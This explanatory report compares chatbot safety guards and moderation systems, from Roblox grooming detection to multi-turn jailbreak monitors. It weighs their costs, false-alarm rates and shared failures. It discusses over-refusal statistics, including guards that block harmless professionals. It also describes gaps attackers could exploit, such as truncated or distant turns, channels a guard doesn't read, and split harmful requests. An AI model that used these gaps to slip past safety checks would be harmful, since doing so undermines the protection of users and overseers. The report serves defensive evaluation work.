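Grooming means building a child's trust to exploit them. It is a useful comparison because moderators of human chat have dealt with slow-building harm for longer than chatbot providers have. For example, "Where are you from?" is a normal question between two players of a game, but it may be a sign of grooming after questions about age and a suggestion to move to another app.

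In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this on a gaming platform popular with children. They collected 2,040,839 public chat messages from 105,214 users in four games in 2024 and 2025. They grouped the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each, because whether a message is grooming depends on the lines around it.

Two people labelled a sample of 2,000 conversations, finding 1,680 safe and 287 unsafe and excluding 33 that were not in English. The researchers used these labels to choose among four language models. The best, gpt-oss-120b, caught 71.4% of the unsafe conversations with a precision of about 32%. Those figures imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the safe ones, even with 50 lines of context. A platform could not block children's chats on that basis, but the model was useful for choosing which conversations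 people should read.

In the full collection, the model marked 5,208 conversations as definitely unsafe. The researchers then read samples from each category until they stopped finding new patterns.

| Category | Conversations the model assigned | Confirmed in the sample read |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 1,425 | 32 of 40 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,350 | 51 of 60 |
| Grooming | 1,255 | 54 of 80 |
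| Sexual content | 1,231 | 39 of 80 |
| Threats and violence | 923 | 49 of 60 |

The confirmed grooming cases included attempts to learn a child's location, arrange a meeting, obtain explicit images or move the chat to another platform. Roblox's filter masked parts of about 4% of the messages but left all of this text visible. Kaushik and colleagues say that grooming dominates the harmful behaviour, but the model assigned more conversations to profanity and bullying. A conversation can fall into several categories, so the counts overlap.

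The confirmation rate for sexual content was probably low because the instructions classed talk about being gay or lesbian as unsafe. That rule would flag many harmless conversations, and giving the model more context would not correct it.

The study makes a good case that people need the surrounding lines to recognise grooming. It doesn't measure how much those lines help a classifier, because Kaushik and colleagues never ran the same model on single messages. Fifty lines of public chat can also mix several people's conversations and cover only a few minutes of a relationship that develops over weeks.

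They infer from the visible messages that Roblox moderates mostly one message at a time. That is probably true of the filter that masks words, but since late 2024 Roblox has also run Sentinel, a system that leaves no trace in the chat (Roblox, 2025). Sentinel compares each message with two collections of examples, one from harmless chat and one from confirmed child-endangerment cases. It then analyzes the pattern of a user's scores over time and passes suspicious cases to human analysts.

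Sentinel doesn't rely on a user's average score, since someone can hide a few dangerous messages among many friendly ones. It measures skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. In this invented example, two users each send ten messages:

| User | Scores | Average | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five at 0.1, five at 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | Eight at 0.1, two at 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

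Skewness identifies B even though the averages are alike. It also avoids penalising people just for sending many messages. If every message from a user scored 0.6, the scores would have no skew, so Sentinel also flags users whose messages closely match the harmful examples overall.

Roblox says Sentinel helped produce about 1,200 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. The company doesn't say how many flagged users its analysts clear, so outsiders can't tell how much innocent chat the analysts read to find those cases.

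## Cost, false alarms and missed attacks compared

Roblox's Sentinel tracks a user's messages over time, while a streaming guard may have only milliseconds to check the latest word. The table compares the main systems.

| System | Text read | Unit judged | Timing | Action | Main published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Transcript | Latest message | Once the message is complete | Operator decides | Flags 11% of harmless English replies |
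| Anthropic's two filters (2025) | Dialogue (input filter); reply alone (output filter) | Prompt and reply separately | Before and during the reply | Blocks | Refuses 0.38 points more of live traffic |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier with probe (2026) | Full exchange and the model's activations | Reply in context | During the reply | Blocks | Refuses 0.05% of live queries |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers | Everything the model reads | Request | Before the reply in at least some cases | Reroutes or refuses | Rerouted under 5% of sessions at launch |
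| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | Prompt and reply so far | Each token of the reply | During the reply | Operator decides | Flags about 86% of unsafe replies in the right sentence |
| OpenAI's two-stage monitor (GPT-5.6) | Prompts and generated text | Prompt or response | During each turn | Blocks; account review may follow | Catches 80.6% of difficult cybersecurity cases |
| Peak + accumulation formula | User messages | Conversation | Before each reply | Blocks | Flags 90.8% of attack conversations and 1.2% of harmless ones |
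| DeepContext | Latest user message and a carried state | Conversation so far | After each user message | Operator decides | Catches 83% of attack conversations |
| STREAM | Dialogue | Dialogue so far | Before the reply | Adds a warning | Cuts attack success on GPT-4.1 from 83.3% to 40.7% |
| TRACE | Dialogue | Dialogue so far | Before the reply | Answers, answers cautiously or declines | Cuts attack success from 74.9% to 14.5% |
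| Sentinel | One user's messages | User over time | After the messages | Alerts analysts | Helped produce about 1,200 reports in six months |

### Which figures can be compared

The last column is not a ranking, because almost no two rows measure the same thing.

Differences in units cause the most confusion when comparing refusal rates. The exchange classifier's 0.05% is a share of queries, while Fable 5's 5% is a share of sessions. If every query had an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, a session of 100 queries would have a 4.9% chance of containing at least one refusal. The reported rates for two equally strict guards could therefore differ about a hundredfold. Fable 5's classifiers were much stricter, since they covered most of biology, but the two rates alone don't establish that.

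False alarm rates also depend on the test material. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guards for encrypted chats, found that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. Twenty-two of the 33 came from a set designed to provoke needless refusals. *Exstill* measured a rate of 6.8% for Llama Guard 4, and Meta's own figure for harmless English replies is 11%. The versions and thresholds may differ as well as the texts, so a buyer who saw only one of these figures could easily misjudge the false alarm rate.

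The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, because live traffic is unlabelled. A benchmark's labels make it possible to separate correct refusals from false alarms, but its mix of harmful and harmless items is very different from that in real use.

The attack success rates for STREAM and TRACE also depend on the chat model's own refusals, while the recall figures for DeepContext and Qwen3Guard count only what the guard caught.

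Comparisons are most reliable when a single study tests every guard on the same conversations and with the same limit on false alarms, as Anthropic's WildChat comparison did.

### What rereading a conversation costs

Suppose a chat has 20 turns of 500 tokens each, counting a user's message and the reply as one turn. A guard that rereads the whole chat after every turn processes this many tokens:

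500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000

If each turn is 500 tokens, a conversation-level classifier that rereads the whole chat after every turn processes 105,000 tokens over 20 turns, while a message-level classifier that reads each turn once processes 10,000. The gap grows with the length of the chat, and at 100 turns the totals are 2,525,000 and 50,000.

The table shows what different designs would need for the 20-turn chat.

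| Design | Tokens the guard processes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reread everything after each turn | 105,000 | Cost grows with the square of the length |
| Reread the last four turns | 37,000 | Ignores older turns |
| Reread with a cache | 10,000 | Uses memory while the chat is open |
| Carry a summary forward | 10,000 | Can't return to the original text |
| Cascade that rereads after one turn in ten | About 10,500, plus the first stage | Misses whatever the first stage passes |
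| Compress the user's messages | About 5,600 | Drops the replies |
| Activation probe | None of its own | Needs access to the chat model's internals |

A guard needs more computation for a long chat than for a short one even if it caches earlier calculations, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, because it still compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A cache also works only while the beginning of the text stays the same. A guard that reads the last four turns drops the oldest one each time, so it has to redo its calculations and gains little from an ordinary cache.

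A carried summary avoids both problems. DeepContext keeps 2,048 numbers between messages, and Mishra and colleagues' network keeps only 256. Zscaler's detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* instead summarises each message separately, and handles up to 24 messages of 256 tokens each. If these were joined into one text of 6,144 tokens, each layer of an ordinary language model would compare about 37.7 million pairs of tokens. Encoding the messages separately reduces this to about 1.6 million pairs (24 × 256²), although combining the summaries adds some work.

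The saving depends partly on the detector discarding text. It truncates messages that exceed a length limit and keeps only the latest 24, while the longest conversations in its test had 102 turns. Any harmful content in the discarded text can't affect the verdict.

The cascade figure assumes that a lightweight monitor reads every turn and triggers a full reread after one turn in ten. The average reread covers 5,250 tokens, so two take 10,500. In practice, rereads probably come later in a chat, when there is more text to cover, so the cascade would save somewhat fewer tokens.

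Activation probes need the fewest computing resources. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a separate guard model's delay and memory use grow in proportion to text length, while those of a probe that reuses the chat model's cache stay nearly constant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested, on saved exchanges, a probe that called a small classifier only for suspicious cases. This setup used about a hundredth of the compute of running the classifier on everything, and it stopped more attacks. However, a company that uses a chat model through an API usually can't read the model's activations, so it needs a guard that reads text.

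### Defensive M2S: giving the guard less text

Another way to save compute is to shorten the transcript. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, January 2026) describes a multi-turn to single-turn (M2S) method that discards the chat model's replies and puts the user's messages in a single list. When the list is bulleted, the average test conversation shrinks from 3,231 tokens to 173, a saving of 94.6%.

Kim fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter guards on 779 conversations, with a separate version for each format. The table shows the share of attacks each guard caught in SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, averaged over three training runs.

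| Guard | Full conversation | Bullet points | Numbered list | Layout like program code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

The best-known result, Qwen3Guard's 93.8%, is hard to trust. It seems to show a guard improving when it reads only about a twentieth of the text. But recall fell by 60 points when numbers replaced the bullet points, a change that shouldn't matter much when the guard has trained on the format it is tested on. Qwen3Guard also scored exactly 54.9% on full conversations in all three runs, so the fine-tuning may have had no effect on the full-conversation version.

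A bigger problem is that Kim gives no false-positive rate for this benchmark. A guard that flagged every conversation would score 100%, so Qwen3Guard may simply have started flagging more conversations of every kind, including harmless ones. On a smaller set, a compressed version of Llama Guard caught 98% of 102 attacks and flagged only one of 93 harmless conversations. But that result didn't hold on the main benchmark, where compressed versions of Llama Guard caught at most about a quarter of the attacks.

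Kim also reports a 93-fold reduction in training tokens, from 15.7 million to 169,153. Generating the chat model's replies accounts for nearly half of the 15.7 million. The rest is based on the assumption that the guard trains on every conversation many times, once at each length. Based on the averages, training once on each full conversation would take roughly 1.5 million tokens, so the compression itself probably reduces the total by a factor of about nine.

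Salmani and Lewis's experiment suggests that dropping the replies is risky, and Kim acknowledges that the method could miss a chat model that has started to comply. The method does save tokens, but the paper doesn't show that a guard can do so without losing accuracy.

### How small error rates grow over a conversation

A guard that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages sounds very accurate. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless messages is:

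1 − 0.999^*n*

This gives about 2% for 20 messages and 9.5% for 100.

Real errors tend to cluster, because a guard that wrongly flags one question about poisons will probably flag the next. Suppose 1% of chats are about toxicology, and the guard wrongly flags 10% of the messages in those chats and none in any others. The overall rate is still 0.1% per message. Over 20 messages, 88% of the toxicology chats will contain a false alarm, or 0.88% of all chats. Even over 100 messages, the share of all chats with a false alarm can't rise above 1%.

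Correlation therefore reduces the number of chats with a false alarm but concentrates the alarms on fewer people. A provider that tracked only the share of interrupted chats would see it fall from 2% to 0.88%, even though toxicologists would find the product nearly unusable.

False alarms compound across messages, which also affects comparisons between message-level guards and conversation-level monitors. A guard that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, with independent errors, would flag about 1.2% of harmless 12-message conversations. Corll's formula flags the same share of harmless conversations, although 1.2% is twelve times the guard's per-message rate.

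A conversation-level monitor that runs after every turn also has many chances to raise a false alarm. Its verdicts are probably more strongly correlated than those of a message-level guard, because it processes mostly the same text each time, so its cumulative false-alarm rate should grow more slowly.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose that one chat in 10,000 is harmful. A guard catches 90% of the harmful chats and flags 1.2% of the harmless ones, which is roughly how Corll's formula performed. A second check examines only the flagged chats. It confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The table shows the result for a million chats.

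| Stage | Harmful chats | Harmless chats | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 90 | 11,999 | 0.7% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 81 | 1,200 | 6.3% |

After the first check, fewer than 1% of the flagged chats are harmful. Corll reports 81.5% precision with almost the same error rates, because 5.5% of the test conversations were attacks. Zscaler's detector had 95.9% precision on a test where 41.7% of the conversations were jailbreaks, but with the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.3% if one chat in 10,000 were harmful.

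The first check flags about 133 harmless chats for each harmful one, so blocking every chat it flags makes sense only if letting a harmful chat continue is at least 133 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one. This is plausible for a chat that helps someone build a biological weapon, but not for one that produces an insulting joke.

Escalation is usually the better trade-off. In the example, the second check clears nine tenths of the false alarms before they block an answer, but misses nine more harmful chats. Its 10% false-positive rate is set high on purpose, because harmless chats that one guard wrongly flags are probably harder than average for the next. Even so, only 1,281 chats in a million remain for a slower model or a person to examine.

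False alarms also do less harm when a provider uses rerouting, as with Claude Fable 5, or warnings, as with STREAM, so the provider can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

### When context clears a message and when it taints one

False alarms also depend on the context the guard receives with a message. *DailySafe* (2026) tested this on chat models using 60 pairs of conversations that differed in one earlier user message. In one pair, a garage has 2.10 metres of clearance, and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. The final request, images and earlier replies are the same in both versions.

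The four models went along with the user's plan in 3–17% of trials when the earlier message created a risk, and in 71–85% when it removed the risk. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the difference is large. A guard that read only the final message would have to treat both versions the same way and would therefore be wrong about one of them.

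Conversation history can help a guard reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the JDPI detector, which scored either each user message alone or all the user's messages so far. The paper counted a conversation as flagged if the detector fired at any turn.

| Input | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations missed |
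|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 51.2% | 6.3% |
| User's messages so far | 22.0% | 4.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 82 harmless and 142 harmful conversations. When the classifier saw the conversation history, false alarms fell from 42 to 18 and misses from 9 to 6. The drop in false alarms is convincing, but a 22% false alarm rate is still far too high for a guard that blocks what it flags. The three fewer misses could easily be due to chance. A different classifier in the same test flagged every conversation with or without the history, so adding history does not help every classifier.

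A guard should allow a message when the context changes what the answer would do. The height of the vehicle is a good example, because users who lie about it mainly endanger themselves. A claim to be a nurse or a security researcher is weaker evidence because, although it may well be true, attackers can type it just as easily and gain from being believed. A guard will miss attacks if it accepts every stated purpose, but it will block many professionals if it ignores them all.

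In other cases, context makes a mild message more suspicious. "Can you make that more specific?" is harmless after a soup recipe but worrying after partial instructions for making a poison. *TRACE* takes the model's earlier replies into account for this reason, which makes sense when the new answer would continue them.

Flagging a request because of earlier text makes much less sense when that text has nothing to do with the request. Like Fable 5's classifiers, the cybersecurity checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A harmless request to reformat a table could in principle trigger the guard because malware samples are stored in the same folder. A guard therefore needs to judge whether the risky text would affect the answer, which is harder than detecting it.

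### What each kind of guard misses

A guard that reads only user messages misses harm that first appears in the replies, and one that reads only a reply can miss a coded answer. Even an exchange classifier with the full history can pass a series of pieces that are each acceptable alone but harmful together.

*NEXUS* (2026) gives an extreme example from agents that use tools. When the safety system checked each step separately, it caught none of the 95 dangerous steps in a set of test sessions. When it also kept a record of each session, including permissions gained and data exposed, it caught all 95. It flagged none of 25 harmless sessions, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 11%. The researchers wrote the sessions themselves and added the record specifically to fix this weakness, so real attacks would probably be harder to catch.

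A classifier that reads more of a conversation doesn't always judge it better. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that scoring only the latest user turn discards the context, while scoring the whole history at once mixes a harmful turn with all the harmless ones around it. As a compromise, the paper scores a sliding window of recent turns and keeps the highest score. This can still miss an attack whose parts are too far apart to fit in one window, but lengthening the window can dilute a single dangerous request.

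A conversation-level monitor may also flag an attack too late. Mishra and colleagues use a compliance signal that tracks declines in refusals over six turns and, by their own analysis, needs at least six turns after a decline begins to detect it. A user may have the harmful answer by then. Such a monitor works best alongside a guard that checks each reply.

Neither kind of guard can connect separate chats, which is a job for the slower account reviews.

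### When a guard and a trained refusal fail together

Layered defences work best when they don't fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses this condition for AI safety in general.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship for two layers that receive the same input:

*P*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

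Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If a model and a guard each miss 10% of attacks, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the guard still cuts successful attacks almost in half, but independent errors would have cut them by 90%.

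The best measurements of this effect concern agents' actions, not chat. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and together missed 5.2%, about five times what would be expected if their errors were independent. A fixed set of text rules missed 13.4% alone but 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the prediction for independent errors. Adding a weaker guard that works differently can therefore reduce misses more than adding a stronger one that works the same way, at least until attackers learn the rules.

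Anthropic's probe and external classifier rank attacks less similarly than two external classifiers do. Anthropic chose the weights for combining them using the same attacks on which it reported the result, so the published gain may be slightly too large. Equal weights worked nearly as well, though, which suggests that the bias is small.

Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to their design. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on an older open model, Vicuna-7B. When they accounted for how easily the unguarded model gave each harmful answer, most of the correlation between the safeguards' failures, excluding the guard model's, disappeared. If a chat model readily gives some kinds of harmful help, every layer that fails to recognise those requests will seem to share a weakness. Stronger trained refusals on those subjects might then help more than another guard.

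A chat model's refusals are easily mistaken for the guard's. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) told them apart by counting the guard's fixed refusal message. When the guard read what the attacker had sent, it produced 41–45% of the refusals, and the chat model produced the rest. The guard's share was zero when the harmful request arrived through a channel the guard didn't read, and 99% when the evaluators gave the guard a plain version of the disguised request, which no real guard would receive.

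Running a system with and without its guard shows what the guard adds better than counting blocks does, because the model might have refused the blocked prompts anyway. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) made this comparison with 520 plainly harmful prompts. The chat model alone answered 349 and refused 171. When the guard, called Jev, screened the prompts first, it blocked 517. That is over 99% of the set, but Jev prevented at most 349 answers, about two thirds of the set.

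Jev also raised the number of refusals on 250 safe but alarming-sounding prompts from 3 to 27. Jev blocked 24 of the 27, and the chat model refused the other three. Because a harmless message goes unanswered if any one layer blocks it, a provider wants layers that raise false alarms on the same messages but miss different attacks.

Combining many safeguards can cause a high rate of false alarms. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of seven safeguards when each ran separately. The combined system refused 83%, slightly more than the 81% expected from independent errors, because some layers changed the text or reply that other layers received. The prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The guard model provided nearly all of the protection, cutting the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while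 most of the other layers barely changed it.

Testing the layers separately also made the system look safer than it was. Based on their individual results, the six layers other than the guard model should have let through 47% of the attacks, but 57% succeeded when the researchers attacked all six together. A provider that multiplies the published miss rates of its guard and its chat model could be wrong by much more, because multiplying assumes that the two miss attacks independently.
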